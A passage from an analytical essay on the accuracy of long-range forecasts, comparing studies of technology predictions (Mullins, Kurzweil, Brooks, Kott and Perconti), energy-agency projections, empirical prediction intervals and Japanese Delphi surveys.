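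Mullins tested the choice of 30% by trying bands from 0% to 100% of the horizon. The comparisons between forecasting methods and random guessing held until the band changed by about 20 percentage points. These tests don't show whether error depends on the horizon, because the bands still widen in proportion to it. Testing a band with a fixed width in years would have been more informative.

### A random guess also improves with the horizon

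Mullins compares the hit rates with those of an uninformed guess. The guess treats the event as equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, which is the longest horizon in the data (36 years) plus the largest date error (23 years). The band around a forecast $\tau$ years ahead covers $1 + 0.6\tau$ calendar years, so the guess succeeds with probability

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1 + 0.6\,\tau}{59}$$

This is 12% at ten years and 32% at 30. Mullins averages it over all horizons from 1 to 36 years, gets 21%, and uses that figure throughout. But the longer forecasts had a much easier guess to beat, and the comparison looks different when each group has its own baseline:

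| Planned horizon | Forecasts graded | Hit rate | Random guess at that horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 260 | 36% | 23–38% |

The ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, while those beyond 20 years may have done hardly better than guessing. If so, skill falls as the horizon lengthens, even though the same data seem to show that horizon has no effect.

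Relying heavily on these baselines would be a mistake, because they assume that the event is certain to happen within the 59 years, and 44% of the forecasts had no dated event. Muehlhauser's doubts about them seem right on that point. But any guess that spreads its probability over many years will do better as the band widens, so a fair baseline for timing forecasts would also have to rise with the horizon.

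Mullins also concludes that every forecasting method did better than guessing, but the test could not show this. It assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and could only find evidence that a method was worse. Forecasts from expert opinion were correct 17% of the time, compared with 21% for guesses. Because the difference was not statistically significant, Mullins reports the result as a success for the experts.

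### Forecasts that were never about timing

The 30% rule makes sense for a forecast that something will first happen in about a certain year. Many long-range forecasts instead describe the state of the world in a given year, such as "The world will have six billion people in 2000." If the population passed six billion in 1990, that forecast would be wrong, but the error would have little to do with timing. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, another version of Muehlhauser's essay, objects that Mullins treats all forecasts as forecasts of timing, which often leads to odd verdicts, and advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

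Some of the graders' verdicts were odd. For five of the 12 forecasts that Mullins removed as outliers, they dated the event to before the forecast was made. In the 1964 RAND survey, for example, experts predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so the forecast was recorded as 42 years off, but the experts surely knew about bazookas and meant something else.

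Forecasts that gave a range of years cause a different problem, because Mullins used that range instead of the 30% band. NASA predicted in 1975 that between then and 2000 the US space programme would collect more data in space than it had in 1974. The graders found that data collection was growing, dated the event to 1988 and recorded an error of half a year from the midpoint of the range. This counts as a hit at a horizon of over 20 years, although it is hard to see how the forecast could have failed. A hit rate gives it the same weight as another forecast in the same NASA report, that a single Earth-observation satellite would send back ten trillion bits a day by 2000. That still had not happened when the graders checked again in 2018.

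### Why the two sets of results differ

If accuracy fell over the first ten years or so and then levelled off, that would explain why Fye and colleagues found a decline with horizon and Mullins, who had no forecasts shorter than ten years, did not. It would not explain why the two studies, using the same grading rule, found different hit rates (14% and 33%) for forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead.

Differences in subject matter don't explain the gap either. Mullins found hit rates ranging from 18% for forecasts about the economy to 41% for those about population, but the rate for technology forecasts was 37% (47 of 128), close to the 35% for the whole collection. Long-range technology forecasts had more than twice the hit rate in Mullins's collection that they had in that of Fye and colleagues.

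The choice of documents is a better explanation. The two NASA studies account for 65 of Mullins's graded forecasts and 34 of the hits. If all 65 count as technology forecasts, the other 63 technology forecasts had 13 hits, or 21%, which is much nearer to 14%. NASA's forecasters predicted things like data rates and antenna sizes, often from trends, in a field where their own agency did much of the work. Open Philanthropy also picked its documents partly for their analytical rigour, while the defence project drew on a broad range of material from universities, industry and government.

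Method is closely tied to the choice of documents, because nearly every document in the 2018 study used a single method. Quantitative trend analysis had a hit rate of 48%, models 38%, scenarios 30% and expert opinion 16%. Almost all the expert forecasts came from the RAND survey, so nobody can tell whether the low figure reflects experts in general, this survey, or the sort of question it asked. ("Automation will have advanced further" is one of the vaguer ones.)

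Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Mullins's longer-range forecasts don't fit that pattern. Only a third of the expert forecasts had a dated event, compared with two thirds of those from quantitative trends. Perhaps experts are good at telling which current projects will succeed, and that knowledge stops being useful after a decade. However, a single survey from 1964 is weak evidence for this explanation.

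The horizon groups may also differ mainly in which documents their forecasts come from. Many of the reports made forecasts for 2000, so a 36-year forecast tends to come from the 1960s and a ten-year one from 1990. The United Nations' 1990 study of the world economy up to 2000 supplied 38 graded forecasts, of which 15 were hits. It may account for most of the ten-year group, which had 47 forecasts and 16 hits. In that case, comparing the ten-year group with forecasts of over 20 years largely means comparing one UN report with everything else.

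The defence project provides the better evidence that horizon affects the accuracy of technology forecasts, because it included short-range forecasts and used many more documents. Mullins's 2018 study is weak evidence against such an effect. Its hit rates were flat across horizons, but errors measured in years could still have grown steadily with the horizon, and the mix of documents could have hidden a real fall in accuracy.

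### Forecasts that share a target year

In some collections, all the forecasts have nearly the same horizon, so we can see how much accuracy varies for other reasons. The best known is a list of 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Albright (2002) had a panel reassess the list after 2000 arrived, in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

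Muehlhauser (2017) reports that eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The panel gave its best ratings to forecasts of cheap, high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. Forecasts of human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated.

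Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% were right in computers and communication, but less than about 50% were right in every other field. All 100 forecasts looked 33 years ahead, so the planned horizon cannot explain the gap. Albright attributes it to the fact that computing and communication were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This fits the hindcasts, where steady trends were predictable to within a few years even a decade or two ahead.

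Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Their meaning isn't entirely clear, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected about that share to come true, which is far more than did. He points to the book's second list, of 25 less likely innovations, on which they would have accepted bets at odds of up to five to one. Those odds correspond to a probability of up to 83%, so Kahn and Wiener should have considered each item on the main list even more likely. If he is right, they were very overconfident.

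This looks like a strong optimistic bias, but Fye and colleagues found that events came early as often as late. Both can be true, because date errors can be measured only for events that happened. In Mullins's 2018 collection, the dated events came about a year earlier than forecast on average, but almost half of the forecasts had no dated event.

An older collection gives a similar overall score. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions made by Americans in that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to it. Specialists in a subject were no better at predicting it than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

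### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more optimistic conclusion about long-range forecasting. They collected forecasts made in the 1990s about warfare in 2020, 20 to 30 years ahead. They drew 81 statements, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided", from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, the papers of an Army study group and a novel.

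Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements, with at least four grading each one. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, anywhere in the world by 2020, the system had passed its qualifying tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

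Kott and Perconti describe their figure as far higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose someone in 1996 forecast a weapon for 2020, and armies were using it by 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, but it would be a miss under the 30% rule, because the accepted range would start around 2013. Albright's panel did not penalise early arrivals either, since it asked whether an innovation had arrived by the end of the century.

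A hit rate for forecasts of the form "by 2020" mostly reflects how cautious the forecaster was. If the random-walk forecaster always gives her central date, the event arrives by then half the time, so she scores 50% at horizons of 1, 10 and 20 years, however large her errors become. If she adds one typical error to every date, she scores 84% at every horizon without knowing any more than before. An average of 0.76 might therefore come from good foresight, cautious dates or a choice of safe topics.

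Several other choices affected the score. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to assess and turned hedged forecasts ("it is possible, if sufficient progress is made") into flat assertions. They published in 2018, so the graders had to judge some systems before the deadline, and a few forecasts graded as misses may since have come true. Some statements on the list also nearly contradict each other. One source predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while others predicted that lasers would shoot down aircraft, and two statements about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. These four statements are almost half of the nine about weapons fired at visible targets, which helps explain why that category averaged only 0.50.

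In 1992 the National Research Council published STAR 21, a large study of technologies for the Army of the twenty-first century. Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009), in *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*, report that about a quarter of its predictions were right on target by 2008. The rest were too optimistic, too cautious or wrong. Kott and Perconti's collection, which has much the same customer and period, scored 76%. The STAR 21 predictions were assessed after only about 15 years, but by a stricter standard, since "right on target" excludes progress that came faster than expected. The gap between the two scores is therefore better evidence of the effect of grading than of the effect of horizon.

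Scores again differed widely by field. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare, and command and control averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti found the gap statistically significant whether or not they counted half-true forecasts as correct (p = 0.004 and 0.035). They acknowledge that the reasons are far from obvious.

Caution may be one reason forecasts about computers scored well. Lyons and colleagues list computer memory and distributed processing among the technologies that STAR 21 underestimated. A forecaster who underestimates computers will usually pass a test based only on whether a technology exists by 2020, since it arrives early. Caution probably isn't the only reason, because Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and they penalised forecasts when the technology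 arrived early. They had no explanation for the difference either.

All of these studies grade only what the forecasters thought to mention. STAR 21 failed to anticipate the impact of the internet and the World Wide Web or the spread of wireless technology, and a hit rate cannot count such omissions. Kott and Perconti consider this a deeper limitation than the difficulty of grading. It probably matters more at long horizons, because the unexpected has more time to appear.

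The gap between fields was 22 points in Kott and Perconti's study and at least 30 in Albright's, while the gap between short and long horizons in Fye and colleagues' study was about 24. The studies' rules differ too much for a precise comparison, but field seems to matter about as much as horizon. A different mix of fields at short and long range could therefore hide or reverse the effect of horizon.

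## The same forecaster or agency graded at several horizons

Pooled collections mix forecasters, fields and grading rules, so a gap in error between short and long horizons can come from any of these. Following a single forecaster removes some of these differences. If one person makes predictions for 2009 and 2019 at the same time, her skill, temperament and knowledge are the same for both.

Even when one forecaster makes all the predictions, her questions about one year will differ from her questions about another. Comparing an organisation's yearly forecasts of the same quantity removes that difference. Forecasts of American energy use in 2010 published in 1990, 2000 and 2009 all have the same right answer, so a change in their accuracy can't come from a change of subject.

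### Ray Kurzweil at 10 and 20 years

In 1999 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicts what technology would be like in 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) and the 2019 predictions in 2020. Both times he split the text into separate statements, which the volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false.

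| | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned horizon | 10 years | 20 years |
| Statements | 172 | 105 |
| Volunteers | 9 | 34 |
| Individual ratings | 531 | 3,078 |
| True or weakly true | 42% | about a quarter |
| False or weakly false | 46% | about two thirds |

Kurzweil's predictions were much less accurate at 20 years than at 10. This is fairly good evidence that his accuracy fell with the horizon, but how much it fell is uncertain for two reasons.

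The two assessments used different grading rules. *Assessing Kurzweil* gave the 2009 predictions until 2011 to come true, because Armstrong thought Kurzweil had forced many of them into a ten-year format. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* required predictions to be true in 2019 itself. The ten-year forecasts could therefore come true up to two years late, or 20% of their horizon, while the twenty-year forecasts had no such leeway. Volunteers grading the 2019 predictions also had to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most teaching would happen remotely, which was false in 2019 but looked much more accurate a few months later.

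The other reason is that graders disagree. A second group of volunteers rated the 2009 predictions under nearly the same instructions and found only 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. The two groups are 12 percentage points apart on the same predictions, compared with a gap of about 18 points between the two horizons. In the 2019 round, the standard deviation of the ratings for a statement averaged 0.97, where 0 means full agreement and 2 means an even split between "true" and "false".

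Kurzweil rated his own 2009 predictions far more favorably, judging 102 of 108 correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he rated 89 of these "entirely correct". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's method counts that as two predictions, a false one about long-distance roads and a true one about local roads that was easy to get right.

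Many of the 2019 failures also come from one large mistake Kurzweil made about virtual reality, which appears many times in the list. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements. They judged all five false, and all five were about lifelike virtual presence, such as three-dimensional phone calls and convincing artificial touch.

Armstrong has suggested regrading Kurzweil's 2019 list in 2029 and 2039, which could show how his errors depend on the horizon. If everything arrives ten years later than Kurzweil expects, most of the list should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, most of it should be true by 2039. Under either pattern, the 2009 list would come true around 2019, so only the longer forecasts can show whether the delay is fixed or grows with the horizon.

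Kurzweil has also forecast one event repeatedly. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, points out that in 2001 Kurzweil expected medicine to be adding more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year by 2011. In 2016 he expected this by 2029. Over those 15 years the predicted date moved 18 years later, so the event went from 10 years away to 13. Luu chose the example to criticise Kurzweil, and it is only one event, but it shows how a forecaster can keep the same optimistic bias for 15 years without forecasting more than 13 years ahead.

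### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) covers much longer horizons. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

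Arb searched about a third of the three men's non-fiction. It graded each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and scored its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on). The percentages below leave out the ambiguous predictions, and "difficult" means a score of 4 or 5.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct, difficult predictions |
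|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Most of the predictions had no date. Arb generally gave an undated prediction the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones, and Karnofsky ignored the few predictions that looked less than 30 years ahead. The data therefore can't show how any of the three did at different horizons, and comparing their scores with Kurzweil's doesn't establish that accuracy recovers after 20 years.

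They do show how much forecasters differ when all of them look far ahead. Clarke and Heinlein differ by over 50 points on difficult predictions, though Heinlein's figure is based on 17 cases and the difficulty scores are Arb's guesses. Heinlein's correct predictions were often claims such as the impossibility of time travel. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in preparation, and that people would use telephone screens to read documents. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

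Karnofsky concludes that the three records are mediocre but not hopeless, and he calls Kurzweil's between mediocre and fine. Luu objects that this reading of Kurzweil is too generous because it counts "weakly true" as true. If a prediction has to be right as written, only a rating of "true" counts as a success, and only about 12% of the 2019 ratings were "true". Using a list of predictions on Wikipedia, Luu scored Kurzweil at 7%, while a supporter using the same list scored him at 86%.

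Luu is right that the lenient count inflates Kurzweil's score, but a stricter rule lowers the score at both horizons. Luu's objection matters more for judging whether Kurzweil is a good forecaster than for judging whether his accuracy falls at longer horizons.

Luu gives the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for predictions made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. He finds that the futurists scored nowhere near 50% even on their near-term predictions, and he thinks Yegge did better because he knew his subject in detail. If he is right, long-range forecasts appear less accurate partly because of the kind of person who makes them, not just because of the horizon. However, Luu picked his accurate forecasters from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison.

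### Rodney Brooks and "no earlier than"

Unlike most of the predictions in this section, Rodney Brooks's were meant to be graded. Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. He finds this a little ironic because he thinks many readers in 2018 took him for a pessimist.

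Brooks mostly gives one-sided dates. "NET 2028" means something will happen no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means it will happen by then, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he takes to end in 2050. A NET forecast is correct if the event comes in the stated year, in any later year, or never. The military forecasts for "by 2020" were the opposite, since an event could come at any earlier time and still make them correct.

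This makes Brooks's hit rate a poor guide to his errors. He predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he was right. But anyone who took 2027 as his best guess would have been badly misled, and Brooks now calls the date probably wildly optimistic.

His forecasts with a latest date are more informative. He expected two companies to have launched people into orbit on US rockets by 2022, but the second did not do so until 2024. He expected suborbital tourist flights to run more than once a week by 2026. In January 2026 he thought weekly flights by 2028 were becoming plausible, because Blue Origin had announced more vehicles and a second launch site. At the end of that month, Blue Origin paused its suborbital programme for two years to work on a Moon lander. He did better in predicting that the next big thing in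 AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In his view, large language models fulfilled that forecast in 2023.

Brooks's predictions have become harder to grade because the words in them have changed meaning. In 2018 "flying car" meant a vehicle that could both drive and fly. Now it usually means an electric helicopter with no wheels. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service that looked and felt like this in San Francisco eight years early. He doesn't count his prediction as wrong, partly because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. That is a defensible reading of what he meant, but a passenger might well disagree. One-year forecasts rarely have this problem, because companies have less time to build something slightly different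 and give it the old name.

Brooks's short-range and long-range forecasts can't yet be compared. In July 2026 or soon after, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, scored seven forecasts dated 2026 to 2028 early because he thought their outcomes were no longer in doubt. He counted the one about suborbital flights as a miss and the other six as correct. One of the six was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big US cities before 2028. Waymo would have had to expand from about ten cities to 50 during 2027 to prove it wrong. Every forecast due before 2030 has now been scored, and 19 forecasts remain open, including five marked "not in my lifetime". The record therefore covers horizons of up to about ten years, and the outcomes of longer-range forecasts aren't yet known.

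His revisions give a hint about them. In 2018 he predicted no permanent colony on Mars before 2036. By January 2026 he thought there would be none before 2050. His earliest date had moved back 14 years in eight years, which again suggests he had been too optimistic. This compares one forecast with a newer one, which could also be wrong.

### Agencies that forecast the same year again and again

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes an *Annual Energy Outlook* that projects energy use, production and prices decades ahead. It also publishes retrospective reviews that compare its past projections with what happened. Readers can follow the projections for a single year, such as 2010, from one outlook to the next.

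*Accuracy of past projections of US energy consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2005) examines outlooks from 1982 onwards at several horizons. Projections of total energy consumption 10 to 13 years ahead were off by about 4% on average, and shorter ones by about half that, so error grew with the horizon when the subject was held constant. The projections tended to be too low.

The small errors in projected energy consumption were partly luck, because two larger errors offset each other. Energy consumption equals economic output multiplied by energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of output. At horizons of ten years or more, the EIA's projections of output were more than 15% too high and its projections of intensity more than 15% too low. If each were off by exactly 15%, their product would be only about 2% too low ($1.15 \times 0.85 \approx 0.98$). Anyone who used the outlook to plan for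 economic growth would have faced a much larger error than the one for energy consumption.

Prices are far harder to project than consumption, and the EIA's long-range price projections have often been far too high in some periods and far too low in others. In the early 1980s the EIA expected oil to become more expensive, but the price collapsed in 1986. In the late 1990s it expected oil to stay cheap for a long time, but the price rose several-fold in the following decade. Around 2008 it expected natural gas to cost much more in the 2010s than it did, because it underestimated how much gas would come from shale.

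The solar forecasts of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, have been consistently too pessimistic. In 2009 the IEA forecast that world solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030, according to a 2024 article in *The Economist*. Capacity passed that level in 2016, so the signed date error is −14 years, or two thirds of the 21-year horizon.

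Later outlooks started from the higher capacity the world had reached by then, but for years they still projected that yearly installations would stay roughly level or grow slowly. Installations instead kept rising quickly. Suppose, as a simplified case, that installations grow by 25% a year and every outlook assumes they will stay at the latest figure. The forecast for yearly installations will then be 20% too low one year ahead, 67% too low five years ahead and 89% too low ten years ahead.

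As the target year approaches, each new forecast for it is more accurate than the last, as theory requires of a rational forecaster, but every one is too low. Patton and Timmermann's argument is about the size of errors, so a forecaster can satisfy it while making the same mistake every year. Unlike the random walk of the hindcasts, this example has no scatter, so the past errors would be enough to correct the forecasts.

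Neither agency considers these figures forecasts in the ordinary sense. The EIA's main projection assumes that current laws stay the same, and the IEA's scenarios depend on assumptions about policy. If governments later introduce subsidies, the agency can say that its figures were correct for a world without them, which is a fair defense. But policy has more time to change over 20 years than over two, so a reader who uses the figures as forecasts still faces larger errors at longer horizons.

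### Turning past errors into error bars

If an agency has made the same kind of forecast for decades, its past errors show how much to trust the next one. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on the EIA's outlooks. An empirical prediction interval is a range around a new forecast, with its width set by the errors of old forecasts at the same horizon rather than by a model or anyone's opinion.

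The following example illustrates the procedure with invented numbers. An agency published nine annual outlooks from 2001 to 2009, each with forecasts for one, five and ten years ahead. We calculate the percentage by which the actual figure was above (+) or below (−) each forecast, then group these errors by horizon. The agency's new outlook forecasts 100 at each horizon, and for each horizon we want a range that has an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

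| Horizon | Nine past errors (%) | Average error | Range from lowest to highest error | Range from a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0% | 97 to 103 | 97.5 to 102.5 |
| 5 years | −6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 2, 4, 6, 11 | +1% | 94 to 111 | 94 to 108 |
| 10 years | −5, −2, 1, 4, 7, 9, 12, 16, 21 | +7% | 95 to 121 | 96 to 118 |

The simplest range runs from the lowest past error to the highest. If the new error comes from the same process as the nine old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has a one in ten chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest, so it has an 80% chance of falling within the range. The range in the last column is instead the middle 80% of a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation as the past errors.

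The ten-year range is much wider than the one-year range. It is also lopsided, extending 21 above the agency's forecast of 100 but only 5 below, because the agency's ten-year forecasts have usually been too low. The table therefore accounts for both scatter and bias. A forecaster who thinks the agency has since corrected its bias could instead centre the range on 100.

Ranking past errors to set a forecast's range requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it takes a lot of data. A 95% range running from the lowest to the highest error needs 39 past errors. For annual forecasts made ten years ahead, collecting that many takes 48 years from the first forecast to the last outcome. Fitting a bell curve requires fewer errors, but the resulting range will be wrong if extreme errors are more common than the curve implies.

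Kaack and colleagues compared several versions on outlooks that they had not used to build the intervals. To score them, they used the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to a whole distribution:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most $x$, $y$ is the actual value, and the second term is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will the figure be $x$ or less?" over every possible $x$. Lower scores are better, and a distribution scores well when it is narrow and centered near $y$.

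A bell curve fitted to past errors was comparatively accurate for many energy quantities, and it did better than the range of alternative scenarios that the EIA publishes beside its main projection. Those scenarios show what would happen if, say, oil became expensive or the economy grew slowly, but they come with no probabilities, so a reader can't tell how much of the uncertainty they cover. For prices, Kaack and colleagues recommend using the logarithm of the error, because a price can rise by more than 100% but can't fall by more than that.

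This method requires a forecaster who has made many comparable forecasts. It therefore suits energy agencies and forecasting teams that keep good records better than someone predicting a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### One shock, many misses

At long horizons, the nine errors in each row of the table are not independent pieces of evidence, because the forecasts overlap, as the hindcasts did. Suppose an unforeseen event in 2010 permanently raised the actual figures by about 5%. It would affect the errors of only one of the one-year forecasts (the one made in 2009), five of the five-year forecasts (those made from 2005 to 2009), and all nine of the ten-year forecasts, since the earliest of these was for 2011.

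That one event would add about 0.6 points to the average error at one year, 2.8 at five years and 5 at ten years, which would look like a bias that grows with the horizon. Without it, the ten-year average in the table would be roughly 2% instead of 7%, so an agency that raised its next forecast by 7% would mostly be correcting for an event that may never recur. If no shock fell in the period, the ten-year errors can also be too similar to one another, and the interval will then be too narrow.

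A single event or shared belief can make many forecasts fail together. The oil-price collapse of 1986 made the long-range price projections in every earlier outlook wrong. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. The executives shared one belief about how hard driving is, so these shouldn't be counted as 18 independent failures. Adding more forecasters provides little independent evidence in such cases, and neither does adding more questions from the same forecaster, as Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality show. More separate periods of history would help, but at a 20-year horizon there have been only two or three since the first energy outlooks.

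These comparisons also can't fully isolate the effect of horizon, because changing the planned horizon means changing either the target year or the year of the forecast. If the target year is fixed, a shorter horizon means a later forecast, when the agency may have better models and different staff. For example, a 1987 outlook for 1990 came after the 1986 price collapse, which a 1980 outlook would have had to anticipate. If the year of the forecast is fixed, as with Kurzweil's book, a longer horizon means a later target year, which may be harder to predict regardless of horizon.

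## Expert panels, and whether optimism changes with horizon

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a research group in California, thought that people expect too much of a new technology in its first years and too little of it over the following decades. Forecasters call this Amara's law and quote it far more often than they test it.

If the law holds for dates, the years forecast should on average be too early at short range (a positive error) and too late at long range (a negative error). Larger errors at long range would not be enough to support the law, and neither would optimism that fades to zero, because the average error has to change sign.

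But Amara was talking about effects, and a technology can arrive on schedule and still have a much larger effect than anyone expected. *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* gives an example where the error was in size rather than arrival date. Japan's mobile-phone market grew to more than five times the size in the official forecast.

Suppose a company launches a product and forecasts 100,000 new users every year. It actually has 20,000 users after one year, and the number then doubles annually. After five years it has 320,000 users instead of 500,000, but after ten years it has about 10 million instead of 1 million. Its forecasts of when it will reach a given size are also too optimistic at first and too pessimistic later. It expects 200,000 users after two years and gets them after a little over four, but it expects two million after 20 years and gets them in under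 eight. These errors don't depend on whether the company forecast its launch date correctly. Amara's law could therefore hold for how technologies spread even if it doesn't hold for when they first appear.

### How a Delphi survey works

Much of the evidence about the direction of experts' errors comes from Delphi surveys, a method developed at the RAND Corporation. The organisers list possible developments, such as "practical use of therapeutic methods that prevent cancer metastasis", and ask each expert when each one will happen. They then show everyone a summary of the answers and ask again. Some experts move towards the majority, so the range of answers narrows. The forecast is the median year in the final round, usually published with the lower and upper quartiles.

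Narrowing the range doesn't necessarily make the median more accurate. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that repeating the question pushed the date back by two or three years for about 20% of topics. If the first-round dates were too early, the second round removes a little optimism. Agreement between separate panels is also weak evidence of accuracy. In 1993 the German research ministry published a survey with the same topics as a recent Japanese one, and Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara report that the two countries' dates differed little. The experts may have agreed because they were right or because they had read the same journals.

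The median can also hide a well-informed minority. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes a Japanese panel that answered its questions just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997. The panel expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. A 1971 panel had expected a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000, so the forecast made 26 years earlier was much closer.

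### Half a century of Japanese surveys

Few governments have checked their expert panels' forecasts. *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assessed the experts' estimates in Britain's programme, but Japan has by far the longest record. It has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, each looking roughly 30 years ahead, and later panels have graded the earlier forecasts. The first five surveys each covered between 644 and 1,149 topics.

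The graders sorted topics into "fully realised", "partially realised" and "not realised". The table shows their verdicts from about 20 years after each survey, alongside the share of topics that the experts had expected within roughly ten years. Both sets of figures come from the Institute for Future Engineering's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of why some surveys had done better than others.

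| Survey | Graded in | Short-range topics | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 24% | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 32% | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 27% | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 13% | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 2% | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell from 28% to 10% while short-range topics almost disappeared from the surveys. This is consistent with long-range topics being harder, but the kind of topic changed too. Topics about scientific understanding and widespread use became more common in later surveys, and the Institute for Future Engineering notes that graders find widespread use hard to judge and often grade such topics "partially realised".

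Whether the dates in the 1992 survey were too early or too late depends almost entirely on how you count partial successes. NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, a summary by the Japanese government institute that ran the survey, shows that the experts expected about 80% of the topics to be realised between 2001 and 2010. An unbiased date is as likely to be too late as too early, so if their dates had been unbiased, roughly half of all topics should have been realised by the end of 2009. The graders found that 10% had been fully realised, which would make the experts extremely optimistic, but that 68% had been at least partially realised, which would make them slightly pessimistic.

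I expect the truth lies between these, but the graders were generous with partial credit. By the end of 2009 they had given a rating of "partially realised" to a topic about humanity bringing the earth's heat budget into balance, and to another about artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process.

Yokoo reports that topics with earlier predicted dates were more likely to come true. This pattern would appear even if the experts' bias were the same at every horizon, because graders checked all topics on the same day. A topic expected after five years had 15 more years in which to arrive late, while a topic expected after 18 years had only two. The result therefore doesn't show that long-range forecasts were more optimistic, which would be the opposite of Amara's law.

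The best evidence for long-range pessimism in these surveys comes from topics that the experts had expected to come true after the 20-year check. Between 20% and 30% of these had already come true by then, at least in part. Unbiased forecasts would also produce many early arrivals. The random-walk forecaster in the worked example of the hindcasts typically misses a 25-year date by 7.5 years, so about a quarter of the events she dates to year 25 would happen by year 20. An equal number would happen at least five years late, but a 20-year check is too early to detect them.

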